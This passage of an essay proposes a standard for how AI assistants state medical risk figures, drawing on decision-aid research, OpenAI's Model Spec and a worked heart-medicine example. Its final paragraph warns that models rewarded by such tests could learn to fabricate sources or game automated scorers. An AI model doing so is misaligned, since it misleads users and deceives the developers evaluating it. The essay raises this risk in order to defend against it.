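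An assistant could ask, "If a friend wanted to know how likely headaches are with this medicine, what would you say?" Suppose the user answers, "I'd have a headache 4% of the time." The user has remembered the number but misunderstood what it measures, and the assistant can explain that 4 in 100 people get headaches. A user who repeats "4 in 100" may only be copying the text, so it is better to ask a question that requires using the figure. For example, the assistant could ask which problem in the fact box above is more common among people who take the medicine.

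The evidence for using teach-back in chatbots is thin. Richter and colleagues recorded opinions about teach-back but did not test whether it improved understanding. Good results in a clinic might not carry over to a chatbot, which can't see in a text chat that someone looks confused and may accept wrong answers too readily. A search for trials of chatbots that use teach-back found none. Such a trial would need to test both whether the model recognises users' mistakes and whether users learn from its corrections.

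Many users would also find it tiresome to be asked a question after every number. An assistant could use teach-back only for decisions where misreading a number could cause serious harm, such as whether to stop a prescribed medicine. It could present the question as a check on how clearly it had explained the number.

### Why approval is a poor measure

Asking users whether they liked an answer is much easier than checking what they understood, but the results can mislead. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites* reports that 328 patients preferred ChatGPT-3.5's answers to those of official institutions. Each patient compared two answers to one of five questions. One question was about the effects of radiation from X-ray-guided procedures. The institution's answer put the risk of a skin injury at 1 in 10,000. ChatGPT listed six possible effects, including burns, infertility and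 cancer, but gave no numbers. The average satisfaction score was 5.6 out of 7 for ChatGPT and 4.7 for the institution.

Patients also trusted ChatGPT's answer to one question more than the institution's, by 5.3 to 4.2, even though it conflicted with medical guidance. The question was whether a mother should stop breastfeeding after a CT scan with iodine contrast. The institution cited guidelines in which the contrast is considered safe for both mother and baby, while ChatGPT wrote that the usual recommendation was to stop for a short time. Patients had no way of knowing which answer was right, so their trust had to come from something else, such as tone or detail.

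GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current assistant might well give the guideline's answer. With any model, though, patients can approve of an answer without understanding it. The patients rated whether "the text is understandable", but nobody tested whether they had understood it. Their comments are still useful, as many found the institutions' answers superficial or cold. A developer who trained an assistant only on such ratings could end up with longer, warmer answers that still did not state the risk.

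A simple comprehension question, such as how many people in 10,000 get a skin injury from one of these procedures, would have exposed the problem. A patient could have answered it from the institution's text but not from ChatGPT's.

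## What a standard for numerical advice would require

Testing whether a user understood an answer requires first deciding what the answer should have told them. Writers of patient decision aids have worked on this problem for more than 20 years. The IPDAS Collaboration, founded in 2003, sets standards for these aids. In *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, Stacey and Volk (2021) introduce the 13 articles of its 2021 evidence update. Two of those articles cover probabilities and together make 35 recommendations.

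A standard for assistants also has to be testable by developers, because an assistant writes a new answer for each user and its numbers can't all be checked in advance, as they can in a printed booklet.

### What decision aids already have to do

In the first of the two articles, Bonner and colleagues advise writers to use numbers rather than words alone, to say which people a number describes, and to keep the same period and denominator for every option. They also advise writers to do the arithmetic for the reader and to avoid the 1-in-X format. *Current challenges when using numbers in patient decision aids* (Trevena, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) adds that an aid should give the absolute risk with and without a treatment, or the absolute difference, and should never give a relative reduction on its own.

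People can misread a percentage when it doesn't specify the group it refers to. In an example from Bonner and colleagues, a doctor tells a patient taking the antidepressant fluoxetine that there is a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients have one, but the patient may think that she will have a problem in 30% of her own sexual encounters.

Numbers do seem to help people understand risks. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* reports that people in trials of decision aids were 1.7 times as likely to judge a risk accurately if their aid gave numerical estimates. According to Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, the later Making Numbers Meaningful review's evidence for the 35 recommendations ranges from strong to absent. The review and IPDAS both advise against using the number needed to treat, but for different reasons. Trevena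 and colleagues reject it because it makes people overestimate a treatment's effect, whereas the newer review found that it makes people less willing to act. Both found that people understand it poorly, so avoiding it is still sound advice.

Answers about screening need extra figures. Trevena and colleagues ask for the number of people who get the disease and the number who die of it, with and without screening, as well as the number of false positives and false negatives. Some countries also recommend an estimate of overdiagnosis, which includes finding cancers that would never have caused harm. One decision aid on mammography gave an estimate of 19 in 1,000 women over 20 years, and women who saw it understood overdiagnosis better.

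Even specialist writers often miss these standards. *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids* found that aids for early breast cancer met between 31% and 92% of the IPDAS criteria, averaging 64%. Among five aids rated in *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension*, one got full marks on all six items about probabilities and another got the lowest mark on all six.

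Official guidelines have similar faults. Trevena and colleagues cite a review that found many US guidelines on cancer screening and prevention gave benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms. An assistant that accurately copies figures from a respected guideline can therefore repeat this mismatch.

### Rules for companies and AI models

Disclosure rules vary in how much they require. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on consumer drug advertising recommends that advertisers who give a relative figure also give the absolute one. The EU's Key Information Document gives savers no probabilities for its scenarios, and European medicine leaflets describe risk in official words that most readers misinterpret. A company can therefore follow a disclosure rule and still leave people with the wrong idea of a risk.

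AI developers also publish rules for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, has several that affect risk numbers:

- If the assistant is unsure of a quantity, it should use words such as "about", a round number or a range. In an example about extinct ice-age animals, "100-150 species" is acceptable and "127 species" is a violation.
- It should express its own uncertainty in ordinary language, such as "I think", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them.
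- The facts in its answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user words the question.
- It should not steer users towards an agenda of its own, for example through selective emphasis.

The second rule avoids the confusion people showed over labels such as "85% confident". The first rule is weaker because readers tend not to notice "about" as a sign of uncertainty. An assistant should therefore normally give a range when research supplies one. An assistant could follow all four rules and still write that a drug "cuts the risk by about 25%" without giving the starting risk. The Model Spec forbids withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, but only if the assistant does so deliberately.

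These rules may no longer apply in this form. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements, describes a larger revision on 29 October 2026 that reorganised the document around five values and removed most of its detailed style guidance.

Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec "a north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six developers. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but did worse on some rules, including the rule on regulated advice, which covers fields such as medicine and finance. GPT-4.1 is now old, and other language models did the scoring.

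In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations for developers. With web search on, these can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot. That should make it easier to give a source, but a cited figure can still appear without the group it applies to, the period it covers or the starting risk.

### A proposed standard

The requirements below combine the research in the earlier sections with the IPDAS recommendations. No organisation has adopted these requirements, and nobody has tested them together. The first seven concern the content of an answer and the last two the assistant's conduct.

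| Requirement | What the answer gives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The event and how serious it is | None, but the number means nothing without it |
| Group | The people the figure describes, and any important difference from the user | Weak: some people misread a percentage when the group is missing |
| Period | The time covered, chosen to fit the decision | Weak: many people add up yearly risks badly |
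| Risk with and without the option | Both absolute risks, with the difference worked out | Strong: relative figures make people more willing to act |
| Harms and benefits in one format | The same unit and denominator for both | Strong: people calculate better with matching denominators |
| Source and date | Where the figure comes from and when it appeared | None, but the user cannot check the figure without it |
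| Uncertainty | A range from research and the main reason for doubt | Weak: readers may overlook or misread a range |
| No format chosen to steer | The good and the bad outcome, with any recommendation kept separate | Strong that framing changes choices, weak that giving both outcomes prevents this |
| A number with every verbal term | "Rare" or "likely" only with its figure, or a statement that nobody knows the figure | Strong: words affect intentions more than numbers do |

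The label "strong" applies mostly to the evidence that the problem exists. Good experiments show that people are keener on a treatment when its benefit is presented as a relative reduction in risk, but they don't show that an answer with all seven content items leads to better decisions.

An assistant can meet the group requirement without estimating the user's personal risk. Trevena and colleagues report that online calculators for heart disease gave different results from the same clinical data, and that patients often distrust personalised estimates. In a review of 25 trials of computer-based decision aids, tailoring was associated with lower knowledge, perhaps because the tailoring was superficial. It is safer for an assistant to name the group a published figure comes from and mention how the user differs from that group than to adjust the figure.

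A brief range is a reasonable default for showing uncertainty, because in the later experiment in 12 countries it barely reduced trust. This proposal goes further than Bonner and colleagues, who urge caution about ranges because people can find them unpleasant and hard to understand.

Bonner and colleagues report that labels such as "poor" and "excellent" helped people with low numeracy use figures they would otherwise have ignored. But in a study of breast cancer risk, people told that their risk was above average were more inclined to choose preventive treatment than people told it was lower, even though the risks were equivalent. If an assistant calls a risk "high", it should give the figure it is comparing the risk with.

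The last requirement covers risks, not the assistant's confidence in its own answer. "I think this is the right leaflet" doesn't need a percentage.

### One answer, before and after

Suppose a user in their sixties asks whether to take a medicine that prevents heart attacks. In this invented example, 40 in 1,000 people like the user have a heart attack within ten years without the medicine, and 30 in 1,000 have one with it. Serious bleeds rise from 5 to 9 in 1,000. An assistant could answer:

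> This medicine is well worth taking. It cuts your risk of a heart attack by 25%. Serious bleeding is rare, with only 0.4% more people affected.

The percentages are calculated correctly (10 ÷ 40 is 25% and 4 ÷ 1,000 is 0.4%), but almost every phrase in the answer is misleading.

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "well worth taking" | The advice comes first and has no stated reason, so the user cannot tell how the assistant weighed bleeds against heart attacks. |
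| "cuts your risk … by 25%" | There is no starting risk, group or period. A fall from 4 to 3 in 1,000 would also be 25%. |
| "rare" | A risk of 9 in 1,000 is "uncommon" on the European scale, where "rare" means less than 1 in 1,000. Lay readers, on average, take "rare" to mean about 100 in 1,000. |
| "only 0.4% more" | This is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, like the 25%, serious bleeds rise by 80%. "Only" makes the harm seem smaller still. |

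The answer also gives no source and no sign of uncertainty. It names the two outcomes, so it meets one of the seven content requirements. This version meets all seven, with a range, trial length and source that are also invented:

> Out of 1,000 people aged 60 to 69 who have never had a heart attack, 40 have one over ten years without the medicine and 960 do not. With the medicine, 30 have one and 970 do not. Without the medicine, 5 have a bleed that needs hospital treatment and 995 do not. With it, 9 have such a bleed and 991 do not. The medicine therefore prevents about 10 heart attacks and causes about 4 serious bleeds, though studies suggest it could prevent as few as 5 heart attacks or as many as 15, and cause between 1 and 7 bleeds. These figures come from a review published in March 2026. Most of the trials lasted five years, so the ten-year figures assume that the effects continue.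 Have you ever had a stomach ulcer or a serious bleed? If so, your risk of bleeding is probably higher than this.

The table's heading gives the group and the period once, so the rows can be short. Each outcome is stated both ways, which adds two rows but avoids choosing between "970 avoid a heart attack" and "30 have one". The answer describes a serious bleed as one that needs hospital treatment, because "serious" could mean many things.

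The rewrite keeps the 10 and the 4 separate, because subtracting them to say that 6 people benefit overall would treat a bleed and a heart attack as equally bad. The medicine does more good than harm for this group unless someone considers a serious bleed more than 2.5 times as bad as a heart attack (10 ÷ 4), which is for the user to judge. The assistant could offer to talk that through with them, or recommend an option and explain how it weighed the two harms.

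The closing question matters because the answer could reverse the balance between benefit and harm. If people with a past ulcer have three times the usual risk of bleeding, or 15 in 1,000, and the medicine raises it by the same 80%, their risk would become 27 in 1,000. The medicine would then cause 12 bleeds for every 10 heart attacks it prevents.

### Turning the requirements into tests

Developers can run most of the tests automatically each time they change a model.

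| Test | Measure |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Required items present ÷ required items that apply |
| Arithmetic | Calculated figures that are correct, including their units ÷ all calculated figures |
| Words and numbers | Verbal terms with a matching figure ÷ all verbal terms for a risk |
| Stability | Disagreement between opposite wordings − disagreement between repeats of one wording |
| Comprehension | Difference between randomised groups in the share of users who answer correctly |

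IPDASi, a tool for rating decision aids, offers a precedent for scoring completeness, with eight items on probabilities. The misleading answer about the heart medicine scores 1 out of 7 for completeness, or 14%, and the rewrite scores 100%. If nobody knows a figure, an assistant should get credit for saying so.

The choice of items can affect which answers score best. Rebitschek and colleagues scored the same chatbot answers on MAPPinfo and ebmNucleus, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.45 in their first study and 0.31 in their second. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. Developers should therefore publish the result for each item as well as the total, because a model that always names its source and never gives the starting risk could get the same total as one that does the opposite.

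A standard should penalize a wrong figure more than a missing one. OpenAI ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. A test that gives zero for both a missing figure and a wrong one rewards guessing, because a guess might be right.

Software can check the arithmetic by recalculating each difference and percentage, then comparing the starting figures with the source. Checking the units would also catch the error in the misleading answer, which gives "0.4% more" instead of "0.4 percentage points more."

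Testing whether an assistant matches words to numbers correctly requires an agreed scale, such as the European one for medicines. An answer that says "rare" with no figure fails, and so does "rare (9 in 1,000)", because 9 in 1,000 is "uncommon" on that scale. Passing shows only that the assistant uses the scale correctly. Readers may still take the word to mean something else, so the answer must include the figure.

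To test stability, the developer asks the same question several times in one wording, then in the opposite wording. The score is how often the advice differs between wordings minus how often it differs when the wording stays the same. For the repeated runs of the gain-loss experiment described earlier, the score would be 34.3% − 7.1%, or about 27 percentage points. The developer should report both rates, because a model that picked its advice at random would disagree with itself equally often in both conditions and get a perfect score of zero. Canonicalization should lower the score, but the test should include questions that contain no explicit probability to rewrite.

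None of these tests involves a reader. *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids* treats the link between IPDASi scores and people's knowledge as a hypothesis to test, and a checklist for chatbots deserves the same caution. Rebitschek and colleagues also want studies to measure what people know rather than how well informed they feel.

A comprehension trial can run online, like those in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025), which compared descriptions of uncertainty. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either the assistant's usual answer or one that meets the standard, then ask them how many people in 1,000 have a serious bleed with the medicine. If half the people who read the usual answer got this right, and the developer wanted to detect a rise to 60%, the trial would need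 about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it.

This comparison is biased by design, because nobody can learn the number of bleeds from an answer that leaves it out. A third group should therefore read the same figures in a different format, to separate the benefit of including them from that of the layout. Researchers could also ask participants to use the figures, for example by choosing the better option for someone who thinks a serious bleed is three times as bad as a heart attack. For that person, 4 bleeds are as bad as 12 heart attacks, so the medicine does more harm than good.

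The trial should include people with low numeracy and people who face the risk, as IPDAS recommends for decision aids. It should also let some participants ask follow-up questions, since answering them is the main thing a chatbot can do that a leaflet can't.

### Objections and replies

Many users want a short answer. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise for people on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot. The full rewrite above is far longer than the misleading answer, but most of it fits in two sentences: "Of 1,000 people in their sixties, about 40 have a heart attack within ten years without this medicine and 30 with it. Serious bleeds rise from 5 to 9." That is 29 words, against 26 for the misleading version, and it covers five of the seven content items. The source and the range can follow in a third sentence or behind a link. This short form may be enough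 for a question about a mild headache, but a decision about surgery justifies the full table.

No single format will suit everyone. Bonner and colleagues question whether numbers should always come first, because some people may get a clearer message from "you are at high risk". Trials of screening information are inconclusive. Numbers raised uptake of bowel cancer screening in one study, made no difference in another, and lowered intentions to have cervical screening in a third. But these results concern what people did or planned, and lower uptake is not a failure if people understood the choice. The proposed standard specifies the information and the shared unit, but allows a table, a chart or speech. An assistant can start with the gist if a user asks for it, as long as it also gives the number.

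It is harder to agree on the goal, because the organisers of a vaccination campaign may have a different one from a patient weighing an operation. The proposed standard is meant to support an informed choice, as decision aids are. Choosing that goal is a value judgement, and experiments on formats can't prove it right. It suits an assistant because the user has asked a question and has not agreed to be persuaded.

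The company that runs an assistant may have goals other than helping users understand the numbers. In its October 2025 rules, OpenAI generally let outside developers replace the model's neutral stance with their own viewpoint, and acknowledged that users might not know. A drug company or a broker could build a one-sided adviser on a model that passed every test, so the tests should cover the finished product, including the developer's instructions, and not just the underlying model.

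Companies may also worry about liability. "Bleeding is rare" is hard to prove wrong, while "9 in 1,000" can turn out to be false, and a precise figure looks more like personal medical advice. But vague wording protects the company more than the user, who may stop a useful medicine after taking "rare" to mean one in ten. Trevena and colleagues also warn that interactive decision aids may count as medical devices, which brings extra regulation and cost. A voluntary standard can make mistakes easier to trace, because when an answer gives its source and date, people can check whether the source was wrong or the assistant misreported it. The standard cannot decide whether the model's developer, the company that deployed it or the publisher of the source should pay for the mistake.

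Finally, developers may train their models to pass the test. A model rewarded for giving a source, a date and a range could learn to invent all three, and some current models already fabricate references. Checking every figure against the cited document removes much of the reward for this, and an independent tester can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. People also need to check the automated scores, since a model could learn to produce whatever the scoring model rates highly. The comprehension trial is the hardest test to game, because inserting the expected phrases does not help a reader work out how many people have a bleed. It is also the slowest and most expensive, so developers will be tempted to skip it.
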